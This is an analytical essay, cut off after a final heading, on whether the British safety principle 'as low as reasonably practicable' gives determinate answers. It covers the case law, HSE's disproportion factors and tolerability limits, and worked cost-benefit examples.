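# Does ALARP give a determinate answer? Critiques of "as low as reasonably practicable"

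## What ALARP asks for and what its critics dispute

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is a principle of British safety law. It requires the person or organisation that creates a risk, called the duty holder, to keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle applies to chemical works, offshore platforms and ordinary workshops. It sets a goal but leaves the choice of precautions to the duty holder, who must be able to justify not doing more. Critics in safety science say that ALARP often fails to give a single answer for a given case, and that it gives different answers to similar cases.

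The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 mostly uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) instead of ALARP, including in employers' general duties. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risk in Great Britain, holds that the two terms call for the same tests, although a prosecutor must plead the one used in the relevant legislation. HSE relies on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) for the meaning of "reasonably practicable" and concedes that the courts have otherwise given little guidance.

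### Edwards v National Coal Board

Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, reconstructs the case from the law report. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it. The owners had secured the sides of about half of the 400-yard road.

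The Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner in breach was liable unless it could prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable, so the Coal Board had to prove this. The Board argued that nothing had indicated the defect, and that propping every road in every mine, including the safe ones, would be an impossible burden. The plaintiff argued that the court should not even hear evidence of cost. The trial judge found for the Board.

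The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him without adopting the plaintiff's view of cost. All three judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence, but the Board lost because it had not proved any disproportion. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the community interest company CASCAIDr, the Board's officials "never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably support this road, though more than half of the existing roads had artificial support.

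In a passage HSE still quotes, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". He said the owner must, before any accident, weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if they can show "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

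Asquith was building on *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), in which a mineworker put his hand into machinery that an engineer had unguarded for a few minutes to test a repair. The trial judge found for the worker because a couple of trestles or planks would, in the judge's view, have been enough protection. Lord Atkin thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection "so disproportionate" to so short an exposure that the owner had a defence. The two judges reached opposite conclusions on the same facts, before the word "gross" had entered the test. According to Gilles, the decisive point for Atkin was how small the risk was, while for the trial judge it was how little the precautions would have cost.

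*Edwards* also left open how much timbering the owner should weigh against the risk. Asquith was inclined to count all the travelling roads in the Board's mines, since a glassy slant might turn up in any of them. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the fall happened. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the particular mine, with some regard to the owner's obligations as a whole. The choice did not affect the outcome, because the Board had no adequate figures for any of these approaches. With such figures it might have, since timbering the other 200 yards of one road is a modest job, while the trial judge had called securing every travelling road a "stupendous undertaking".

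### How the regulator applies the rule

HSE reads *Edwards* as creating a presumption that the duty holder must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. The guide says that cases in between require judgement and that there is no simple formula for them.

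HSE's principles for inspectors are more definite about what counts as sacrifice. It includes the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and the output lost if, say, a new guard slows a machine down. The duty holder must subtract any savings the measure brings. Its ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling firm must take the same precautions as a rich one. If several measures pass the test, the duty holder must take the option or combination that leaves the least risk, provided the cost is not grossly disproportionate. This applies even if a much cheaper option would leave only slightly more risk.

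In most cases nobody weighs risk against sacrifice afresh. Inspectors first ask whether the duty holder follows relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied. HSE considers risk and cost when it settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. A practice common to a whole industry does not automatically qualify, nor does an unusually strict standard that a few firms have chosen. Where no good practice covers the case, as may happen with a new technology or a complex plant, the duty holder compares risk with sacrifice directly, often by professional judgement alone. If that comparison is not clear-cut, the duty holder may turn to formal cost-benefit analysis (CBA), which converts all the effects of a measure into money. The dispute over ALARP's arithmetic therefore concerns a minority of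 decisions, but these include decisions in industries where one accident can kill many people.

HSE applies the ALARP test within a wider framework, the tolerability of risk, which it first published in 1988 and set out for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The framework divides risk into three bands. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. Between the limits, people tolerate a risk for the benefits of the activity, on condition that the risk is ALARP. HSE gives figures for the limits for the risk of death, and calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense.

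HSE considers both individual risk, the yearly chance of death for one exposed person, and societal risk, the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. It gives societal risk extra weight because it holds that society minds one accident killing ten people more than ten accidents killing one each. The framework remains in force. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the principles of tolerability.

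### The quantified test

An analyst who applies Asquith's test numerically needs an estimate of the deaths a measure would prevent, a monetary value for preventing each one, and a number for how much disproportion counts as "gross".

The estimate comes from quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which models how often a given kind of accident will happen and what harm it will do. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE calls QRA a powerful tool but warns of its pitfalls. A sample of past accidents can mislead if it is too small, or if it is so wide that it includes accidents that developed differently. A short record may also miss the representative events, and using a long one means assuming that the technology has stayed the same.

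The price is the value of a prevented fatality (VPF), the sum that a government assigns to preventing one statistical death. If a measure lowers the risk of death for each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one statistical death, though nobody can tell whose death it prevented. In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million, taken from the appraisal of new road schemes. HSE stresses that the VPF is not the value that society or a court would put on a real person's life.

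The disproportion factor is the number by which cost may exceed benefit before the duty holder may decline the measure. HSE believes that it should rise with the level of risk, but has published no algorithm for setting it. The duty holder must take a measure if

C ≤ F × N × V

where C is the cost of the measure, F the disproportion factor, N the number of deaths that the measure is expected to prevent over its lifetime, and V the VPF. Dividing both sides by N × V gives the same test as a cost-benefit ratio: the duty holder must act if C / (N × V) is no greater than F. Ordinary CBA is the special case in which F equals 1.

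For example, a measure might cost £1 million at a plant where one type of accident would kill ten people. According to a QRA, the measure would lower the frequency of that accident by 1 in 2,000 a year over the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is 10 × 1/2,000 × 20, or 0.1. At a round VPF of £2 million, the benefit is £200,000 and the cost-benefit ratio is 5. The implied cost of averting a fatality, which is the cost divided by the deaths prevented, is £10 million. The measure would fail an ordinary CBA. Under ALARP, the duty holder must install it if the disproportion factor is 5 or more, and may decline if the factor is lower.

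The ratio is only as reliable as its inputs. It rises to 10 if the VPF is £1 million, HSE's 2001 figure, instead of £2 million. It also rises to 10 if the VPF stays at £2 million but the QRA has overstated the fall in accident frequency by a factor of two. If both apply, the ratio is 20.

Neither the statute nor *Edwards* contains this arithmetic. HSE treats the result of a CBA as one consideration among several, and the courts make the final decision. Critics who show that the formula gives no stable answer have therefore not yet shown that the law gives none, though they may fairly ask what else would provide one.

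### Indeterminacy and inconsistency

Critics often accuse ALARP of both indeterminacy and inconsistency, but the two complaints call for different evidence. A rule is indeterminate if it fails to fix one answer for a given case. Suppose that two competent assessors agree on every fact about the £1 million measure, including the ratio of 5, but only one calls the sacrifice grossly disproportionate. If nothing in the rule shows either of them to be wrong, the rule is indeterminate for that measure. Showing inconsistency takes at least two cases, because a rule is inconsistent if it gives different answers to cases that are alike in every respect it treats as relevant.

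A rule can be indeterminate but consistent. A regulator might require every measure with a ratio below 1, excuse every measure with a ratio above 100, and have no view on the rest. It would treat all measures with a ratio of 5 alike, because it would decide none of them. A rule can also be determinate but inconsistent. If railway inspectors used a fixed factor of 8 and chemical inspectors a fixed factor of 4, every case would have a definite answer. But the £1 million measure would be compulsory on the railway and optional at the chemical works, even though the risk and the sacrifice, the only things Asquith weighed, are the same in both places.

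In practice, indeterminacy tends to cause inconsistency because different inspectors fill the same gap in different ways. A single published factor would help with this, but it would not affect differences that come from using two fixed prices for a death.

Inconsistency is also hard to prove, because the critic has to show that the cases are alike. HSE accepts that an old plant may lawfully run at a higher risk than a new one of the same kind, since fitting a safeguard afterwards costs more than designing it in and the old plant has fewer years left in which to benefit. Because the sacrifice and the benefit differ, the rule prescribes different answers. HSE has also said that the limits for nuclear risk do not carry over precisely to every other industry, because it regards some hazards as more readily acceptable than others. Part of the dispute is whether that is a relevant difference or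 an excuse for an inconsistency.

Critics say that ALARP does not fix the disproportion factor, the method of valuation, the tolerability limits, the unit of evaluation or the probability of an accident. HSE wants the factor to grow with the risk but does not say how fast. An analyst may value effects by converting them all into money, or may use multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), which scores each effect on its own scale and then weights the scores, and the two methods may favour different measures. The tolerability limits determine whether cost can excuse the duty holder at all, and HSE allows them to vary with societal concerns. The judges in *Edwards* disagreed about the unit of evaluation. HSE tells duty holders to assess risk across the whole system, and then to check location by location for places where a measure too expensive to apply everywhere would still be reasonably practicable.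 Grouping measures raises the same problem. If the £1 million measure is combined with another that also costs £1 million but prevents 0.9 deaths, the package costs £2 million for a benefit of £2 million, a ratio of 1. At any factor from 1 to just under 5, the duty holder must buy the package but may refuse the weaker measure if it stands alone. HSE notes that the probability of an accident is generally most uncertain for the less likely events with graver consequences, and these are the accidents for which a duty holder is most likely to need the calculation.

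## How courts and regulators have defined gross disproportion

Asquith did not explain how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE's 2001 guidelines for inspectors add little. HSE says there that "the disproportion must always be gross", whatever the level of risk. It gives no algorithm for setting the extent of the bias towards safety, and tells inspectors instead that this "must be argued in the light of all the circumstances".

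It does suggest arguing from a factor that somebody has already applied in comparable circumstances, either to the same kind of hazard or in the same industry. This may help two chemical works reach the same answer, but it does not help a chemical works and a railway do so. A borrowed factor is also no better justified than it was when first used.

HSE also argues that a larger factor at higher risk compensates to some extent for imprecise estimates, since errors lead to more deaths where the risk is high. The factor therefore has to cover both the law's preference for safety and the uncertainty in the estimates. An analyst who chooses pessimistic estimates and then applies the full factor allows for the same uncertainty twice. If the analyst instead uses central estimates and a factor of 2, the error in the estimates may be large enough to cancel out the entire preference for safety.

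### The published factors

HSE's directorates have nonetheless adopted numerical factors, which HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis list as "rules of thumb". The Nuclear Safety Directorate started from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B Inquiry, a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk, which HSE dates to 1987. The submission put the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE adds that its Hazardous Installations Directorate, which dealt with major hazards such as chemical plants, uses similar rules of thumb. HSE does not explain how the three numbers were derived or why the ceiling is so much lower for workers than for the public.

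HSE's circular for inspectors of major hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, ties the disproportion factor to the tolerability bands instead of to who is exposed. The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, close to the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors use professional judgement between these points. They decide as a team, consider individual and societal risk separately, and insist on a measure if either makes it reasonably practicable. The figures assume cautious estimates of risk and uninflated costs. Even so, HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by an order of magnitude or more, so a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from a ratio of 1.

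A disproportion factor of 1 amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that disproportion always be gross. HSE gives 1 only as a minimum, so the contradiction arises only if someone uses that minimum.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts expect such an explosion once in 100,000 years. Over the plant's 25-year life, the casualties avoided by eliminating the risk are worth £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, multiplies this value by 10, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A company that wants to use a smaller factor has to justify it. With a factor of 2, the limit would be less than £19,000.

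Ireland's energy regulator, which oversees the safety of oil and gas extraction, has turned this burden of justification into a rule. The Commission for Energy Regulation's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013) requires a factor of at least 2, and a "robust justification" for any value below 10. The regulator's main reason is uncertainty. Companies resort to QRA when simpler methods could not settle a decision, and a larger factor is then more prudent. The regulator also points out that little money is at stake when the risk is low. Suppose that a measure cuts a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 by a tenth, for ten people, over ten years. At the regulator's price of €2.4 million per death, even a factor of 10 would require the company to spend at most €2,400.

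The Commission for Energy Regulation also comments on the nuclear origin of the British figures. A nuclear accident may expose a very large number of people to a small individual risk, so the expected number of deaths is high and even a low factor justifies considerable spending. Oil and gas installations expose few people, and the regulator did not want companies to use a low factor as an excuse for omitting cheap measures. This argument is weaker than the one from uncertainty. The expected number of deaths already reflects how many people are exposed, so raising the factor for small groups counts group size twice. The argument also conflicts with HSE's view that accidents with many victims deserve the extra weight. The regulator's observation that existing good practice sometimes implies factors well above 10, as with a spare lifeboat on an offshore platform, supports its position better.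 Its comparison with Britain includes only the two figures for the public and omits the figure of 3 for workers, the group exposed on a platform.

The most recent of these texts is an industry guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA). It accepts that the factor should rise with the risk, but recommends 10 throughout, "unless member companies have previously established their own values". It gives no reason for choosing 10. Because companies may keep their own values, two with identical pipelines could follow the guide and reach opposite decisions.

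UKOPA illustrates the method with fictional pipelines. In a suburb, 100 metres of protective slabs would cost £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years, and would prevent 0.000364 casualties a year. This works out at £8.58 million per casualty prevented, which is 3.4 times a VPF of £2.5 million. Extra patrols on the same stretch have a ratio of 4.1. UKOPA concludes that the risk is not yet ALARP, since neither cost is grossly disproportionate. If the threshold for gross disproportion were 3, the operator could refuse both measures. On a rural stretch, UKOPA rejects relaying the pipe with thicker walls, which has a ratio of 24.9. Slabs there have a ratio of 10.1, which UKOPA calls borderline, and it tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before declining them. One of those assumptions is the VPF, which UKOPA obtained by raising HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices.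 If the VPF were £2.54 million, the ratio for the slabs would drop below 10.

| Text | Factor | What it varies with | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, Sizewell B figures | Up to 3 for workers; 2 or 10 for the public | Who is exposed; for the public, whether the risk is low or high | Higher risk justifies greater disproportion; none for the numbers |
| HSE, major-hazards circular | At least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable band; at least 10 at the upper limit | Level of individual and societal risk | Same, with a warning that uncertainty blurs 1 and 2 |
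| HSE, checklist | Upwards of 1; above 10 unlikely | Severity and frequency of the accident | The greater the risk, the greater the factor |
| Commission for Energy Regulation | At least 2; below 10 only with robust justification | The company's justification | Uncertain estimates; small sums; few people exposed |
| UKOPA | 10 by default; never below 1 | In principle the risk; in practice the company | A factor below 1 would be a bias against safety; none for 10 |

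UKOPA reports that the Irish regulator, now called the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, kept both thresholds in its December 2024 guidance and raised the value it places on preventing a death to at least €3.1 million. The status of the British figures is less certain, because HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines as historical and has referred readers to the National Archive for them while it reviews the subject. UKOPA's guide still cites an archived copy of HSE's cost-benefit principles.

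### The courts on the word "gross"

All of these factors are based on the assumption that British law excuses a duty holder only when the disproportion is gross. The lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) casts doubt on that assumption. Mrs Baker was exposed to noise of 85 to 90 decibels in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989, and lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to make every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

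The Court of Appeal decided in her favour and dated the breach from January 1978. According to a summary by Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, Lady Justice Smith reasoned that a sacrifice somewhat out of proportion to the risk was no defence, because the disproportion had to be substantial enough to be gross. She held that the "quantum of risk" included both the severity and the likelihood of harm. She considered the statutory duty much stricter than the ordinary duty of care in negligence, as the employer also bore the burden of proof.

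The UK Supreme Court reversed this by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, called Smith's demand for "at least a substantial disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. He wrote that employers simply had to show that they did all that was reasonably practicable. In his view the criteria largely match those of the common-law duty of care, and a court weighs the nature, gravity and imminence of the risk and the proportionality of the steps against it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, the two dissenting judges would have required gross disproportion and thought that the employers could reasonably have provided ear protection by 1978.

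Mance pointed out that Smith had relied on remarks in two cases decided before *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). In *Marshall*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered facts very similar to those of *Edwards*. A mine roof fell and killed a man because of "slickenside", a geological condition that nobody could detect before a fall. His side argued that the owner could have propped all the roofs. Lord Reid held that an owner must take any practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He excused this owner because the danger was very rare and the props would have been expensive, fallen far short of complete protection, and given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Keith could not accept that the proportion between risk and sacrifice alone settles the matter, and on that view no disproportion factor could reproduce the legal test.

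How far Mance's remark changes the law is open to argument. He had already decided that the workplace was safe by the standards of its time, so he said that the Court of Appeal's treatment of reasonable practicability did not strictly arise. Later courts may therefore regard his comments as persuasive but not binding. The case was also a civil claim under the 1961 Act, although the crucial phrase is the same in the 1974 Act. But he was giving the lead judgment in the highest court, and a lower court decided *Edwards*. HSE still states in its cost-benefit principles, updated in April 2023, that the courts have decided in favour of gross disproportion. Even if Mance is right, the factor is not necessarily 1. He named no number, and the employer still has to prove its case.

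In *Boyle v Marathon Petroleum* (1999), by contrast, the Irish Supreme Court applied the *Edwards* definition and held that the duty is higher than the common-law duty of care, according to the Commission for Energy Regulation. Two supreme courts have therefore disagreed about whether the same phrase sets a higher duty than the common law does, and the factor's legal basis depends on that point.

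The European Court of Justice had an opportunity to examine the test but did not define it. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission complained that SFAIRP breached a 1989 directive on safety at work. It argued that the directive makes employers responsible for any harm to workers except in circumstances like force majeure, whereas British employers could avoid responsibility by pleading cost. The United Kingdom replied that its defence was narrow because an employer had to meet Asquith's test of gross disproportion.

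The European Court of Justice dismissed the action. It found that the directive does not impose liability without fault. It also held that the Commission had not explained its own interpretation of the extent of the employer's duty clearly enough to prove a breach, so SFAIRP survived without a ruling on what makes a disproportion gross. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complained of the ruling's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". Four years later, the lead judgment in *Baker* undercut the strict reading that the United Kingdom had used in its defence.

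### The £1 million measure and the conflict between the texts

The measure in the earlier example costs £1 million and brings a benefit of £200,000, so its cost-benefit ratio is 5. The published factors divide as follows.

| Text and circumstances | Factor | Most the duty holder must spend | Must it install the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE circular, minimum near the broadly acceptable band | 1, possibly 2 | £200,000 to £400,000 | No |
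| HSE, low risk to the public | 2 | £400,000 | No |
| HSE, workers | Up to 3 | Up to £600,000 | No |
| HSE, high risk to the public | 10 | £2 million | Yes |
| HSE circular, at the upper limit | At least 10 | At least £2 million | Yes |
| UKOPA, default | 10 | £2 million | Yes |
| Commission for Energy Regulation, default | 10 | £2 million | Yes, unless the company can justify a factor below 5 |

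Some of the refusals are less well supported than they appear. HSE notes in its checklist that the inputs to a CBA may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analyst has used the extreme values, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse. With a margin of 3, a duty holder would want a ratio above 6 when relying on a factor of 2, and above 9 when relying on a factor of 3, so a ratio of 5 is not enough in either case.

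Knowing the level of risk removes much of the spread between 2 and 10, because HSE attaches these numbers to different parts of the tolerable band. In the example, the plant's accident frequency must be at least 1 in 2,000 a year without the measure, because the measure would lower it by that much. The Commission for Energy Regulation describes HSE's upper limit for societal risk as a line that passes through 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents killing 50 or more, and through 1 in 1,000 a year for those killing ten or more. The plant's frequency is therefore at least half the 1 in 1,000 limit. Under HSE's circular the factor should be well towards 10, and the duty holder would probably have to install the measure.

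The Sizewell figures give that answer only if the ten people at risk are neighbours. If they are workers, the factor is capped at 3 and the duty holder may refuse. Under the circular, however, inspectors are to treat workers and the public the same way. The two HSE texts therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same plant at the same level of risk, even though HSE describes the rules of thumb behind them as similar. The conflict is substantive, and sorting cases by risk level does not remove it.

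The checklist's explosion example is also hard to reconcile with the circular. Nobody at that plant faces more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death from the explosion, a hundredth of HSE's upper limit for workers. HSE still applies a factor of 10 because the consequences would be severe. The example is only a coarse screening exercise, but an inspector who started from the circular's bands would have little reason to start with so high a factor. The Irish default produces a similar gap at low risk, but that gap is between two countries' regulators, each entitled to its own policy.

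In the circular, HSE requires only that the factor match the end points and rise with the risk, so different calculations can give different factors for the same risk. Suppose that the factor rises from 1 at a yearly risk of 1 in a million, HSE's lower limit for the public, to 10 at the upper limit of 1 in 10,000. For someone whose risk is 1 in 100,000, the factor is 1.8 if it rises linearly with the risk and 5.5 if it rises linearly with the logarithm of the risk. Both methods meet HSE's requirements, but a duty holder considering a measure that costs 5 times its benefit could refuse it under the first and would have to pay for it under the second.

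## Where the tolerability limits come from

Both calculations took HSE's limits as given. Most of these limits appear in HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Sir Frank Layfield, who had conducted the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could discuss them.

| Yearly limit | What it applies to | Main ground |
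|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Risk of death for a worker (upper limit) | Accident statistics from dangerous trades |
| 1 in 10,000 | Risk of death for a member of the public from one large plant (upper limit) | A judgement that the public should bear a tenth of the worker's maximum |
| 1 in 100,000 | Risk of death for people near a new nuclear station (benchmark) | A public inquiry, and what engineers could achieve |
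| 1 in 1 million | Risk of death for anyone (broadly acceptable) | Comparison with everyday risks |
| 1 in 5,000 | Frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more (upper limit) | A decision by ministers about one industrial area |

### The grounds for each number

HSE based the worker limit on the risks workers already put up with. It reported in 1992 that about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group in British industry, such as offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface or roofers, ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate. To turn the statistics into a limit, it also had to judge that an employer may impose a risk that many workers accept, and that the risk fishermen face should not be the standard for everyone else.

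The limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers is older than this justification. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, the radiation regulations of 1985 already relied on it. HSE added in 2001 that its upper limits reflected international agreements and came from the activities that are hardest to control. John Rimington, who chaired the working group behind the nuclear document, later gave another account with McQuaid and Trbojevic. In *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (2003), they wrote that a regulator can find the upper level by identifying the risks that make people give up an activity. Miners and roofers had not given up their work, so on this account their death rates show only that the limit lies somewhere above 1 in 1,000.

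HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 by dividing the worker limit by ten. Its reasons were that workers know the risks they run and have some choice about them, while neighbours have none, and that the public includes especially vulnerable people. These reasons support a lower limit, but they do not explain why it should be a tenth rather than a fifth or a fiftieth. HSE noted that 1 in 10,000 equals the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, but it did not derive the limit from that.

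The figure for new nuclear stations came from Michael Barnes QC, who conducted the inquiry into a planned station at Hinkley Point. He proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to any member of the public. HSE read this as his condition for approving one station, so it kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general. It adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new stations because they could broadly achieve it. Accounts differ on how firm the benchmark is. HSE expected in 1992 that a handful of people near a station might face slightly more than 1 in 100,000, but Rimington and colleagues describe the figure as a criterion, accepted by ministers, that a new station must meet for every member of the public living nearby.

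HSE set the lower limit by comparing it with other risks. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is about the same as the risk of electrocution at home, and HSE reasoned that people do not change their ordinary behaviour because of such a risk if it brings some benefit. In 2001 it added that people face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that by one ten-thousandth. But the comparison works for only one source of risk at a time. A person exposed to a hundred hazards at 1 in a million each faces a total risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the most HSE would tolerate from a single plant.

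The societal limit has the most openly political origin. HSE had studied the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and Parliament discussed its reports. Ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its 2001 societal limit, which has a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, on this judgement. In 1992 it had given the same frequency for a Canvey accident with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries, and had said this estimate was likely to be too high. If it was, ministers accepted a smaller risk than they thought, and a limit based on their decision allows a larger risk than they actually accepted.

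### Melchers's objections

Robert Melchers, an Australian engineer, criticised the ALARP approach in *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001) under five headings: representativeness, morality, philosophy, political reality and practicality. He argued, among other things, that the criteria for tolerable risk can appear to be settled by negotiation. The history of the British limits provides evidence under each heading.

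The limits may not reflect the views of the people who bear the risks. HSE wrote in 1992 that these people, and not only experts, should judge whether a risk is tolerable. Yet a minister told Parliament that only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the 1988 document (Hansard, 1988). The Hinkley Point inquiry then examined the document in public, but the scrutiny came mostly from people with the time and expertise to take part in a planning inquiry.

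The main moral difficulty is the gap between the limits for workers and the public. HSE's case for letting workers bear ten times as much risk depends on their having a choice, but a miner in a village with one pit has little. Rimington and colleagues add that workers are trained and benefit directly from the work. That is a better argument, but it would support a higher limit only for workers whose pay or conditions reflect the danger. Risks and benefits may also fall on different members of the public. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby and benefits others further away. An upper limit caps the risk to the neighbours but does not compensate them for it.

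HSE used the level of risk that people endured to justify a rule about how much risk they may be made to endure. That level has since changed. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, but HSE kept the limit at 1 in 1,000. These figures do not refute the 1992 argument, because they are averages for whole industries and the argument concerned the most dangerous jobs within them. They do show that the limit does not track what British workers accept. HSE would have to defend it as a moral minimum, which it cannot do with accident statistics.

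HSE concedes most of what Melchers alleges about political reality. It wrote in 2001 that the boundaries result from "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what stakeholders value and what is practicable. Rimington and colleagues call the toleration of imposed risk "a profoundly political matter", and acknowledge that a government may refuse a risk that meets the regulator's criteria or accept one that fails them. Negotiation is not necessarily a defect, since no data could show how much risk one person may impose on another. It matters more who negotiates, and over what. A public debate about a limit for all industry is easier to defend than a limit taken from the risk at an existing site. The societal limit is uncomfortably close to being taken from an existing site, because the installations at Canvey Island were already there when ministers had to decide about them.

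Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker on a plant, but HSE declined to adopt it as a regulatory standard because the average depends on who is counted. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,000, the plant fails. If the operator also counts 150 office staff who face no risk, the average falls to 1 in 5,000 and the plant passes, though nobody is any safer. A limit on each person's risk avoids this problem, but companies often misapply it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that some companies divide the individual limit by the number of people exposed, which makes it far too strict. They also point out that individual risk covers every hazard a person faces, so companies cannot directly compare the risk from one type of accident with the limit.

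### The case for having no preset limits

Regulators might answer objections to how they choose limits by choosing them better, but Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, propose abandoning preset limits. Companies in the Norwegian offshore industry had used such limits for more than 20 years and commonly thought that a risk analysis could not be meaningful without them. Aven and Vinnem describe a way to analyse risk without them, and argue that companies can do better by looking for measures that are cost-effective in a wide sense. Their approach is closer to British ALARP than Norwegian practice was, but is not identical to it.

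With a preset limit, the analyst's main result is the plant's total risk, and a designer whose plant passes has less reason to look for further improvements. Under the proposal, which removes the limit, the analyst instead compares what each available measure would achieve for its cost. An error in the estimated risk then changes a measure's estimated benefit in proportion, whereas an error near a limit can completely change the plant's legal position. Someone must still decide how much cost is too much, so the proposal does not settle the argument about the disproportion factor.

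### Crossing a limit by revising an estimate

Suppose a chemical plant is expected to release toxic gas once in 1,000 years, and a release would give each of its ten nearest neighbours a 9% chance of dying. Each neighbour's yearly risk is 0.9 in 10,000, just below the upper limit. The only available measure costs £1 million and would halve the frequency of releases over the plant's remaining 20 years. It would prevent 0.009 deaths, worth £18,000 at a VPF of £2 million. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator need not spend more than £180,000, so it may decline the measure.

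An analyst then revises the chance of death from 9% to 11%. Each neighbour's risk becomes 1.1 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The benefit of the measure rises only to £22,000 and the cost is still 45 times as large, but the operator can no longer refuse it because of the cost. Unless there are exceptional reasons to let the plant continue as it is, the operator must install the measure or close. Raising the factor near the limit would remove this abrupt change only if the factor grew without bound.

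HSE expects much larger errors than this. If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk to the public could be above the upper limit when the estimate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and below the lower limit when it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Together these ranges cover the whole tolerable band. The band for workers is ten times wider, so estimates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are safely inside it.

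In radiation protection, a revised estimate moved the risk from a permitted dose from below the 1 in 1,000 risk limit to above it. According to King's College London, data published in 1977 implied that a dose of 50 millisieverts (mSv) in one year would eventually kill about 1 in 1,600 of the people who received it. This was below 1 in 1,000, so the 1985 regulations adopted 50 mSv as the yearly dose limit for workers. Scientists later revised the estimate upwards. HSE's 1992 figures equate 1 mSv a year with a risk of 1 in 20,000, which would put the risk from 50 mSv at 1 in 400.

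Interim guidance then in effect limited workers to 20 mSv a year, a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 by the same figures. This became the legal limit on 1 January 2000, according to Hansard (2002). According to University of Glasgow guidance, a worker who received 20 mSv every year would not exceed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 until retirement age. This partly vindicates preset limits, because the fixed risk figure gave regulators a clear reason to lower the permitted dose when the science changed. It also shows that a plant's compliance can depend on an estimate that later proves wrong by a factor of four.

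### Ten workers or twenty

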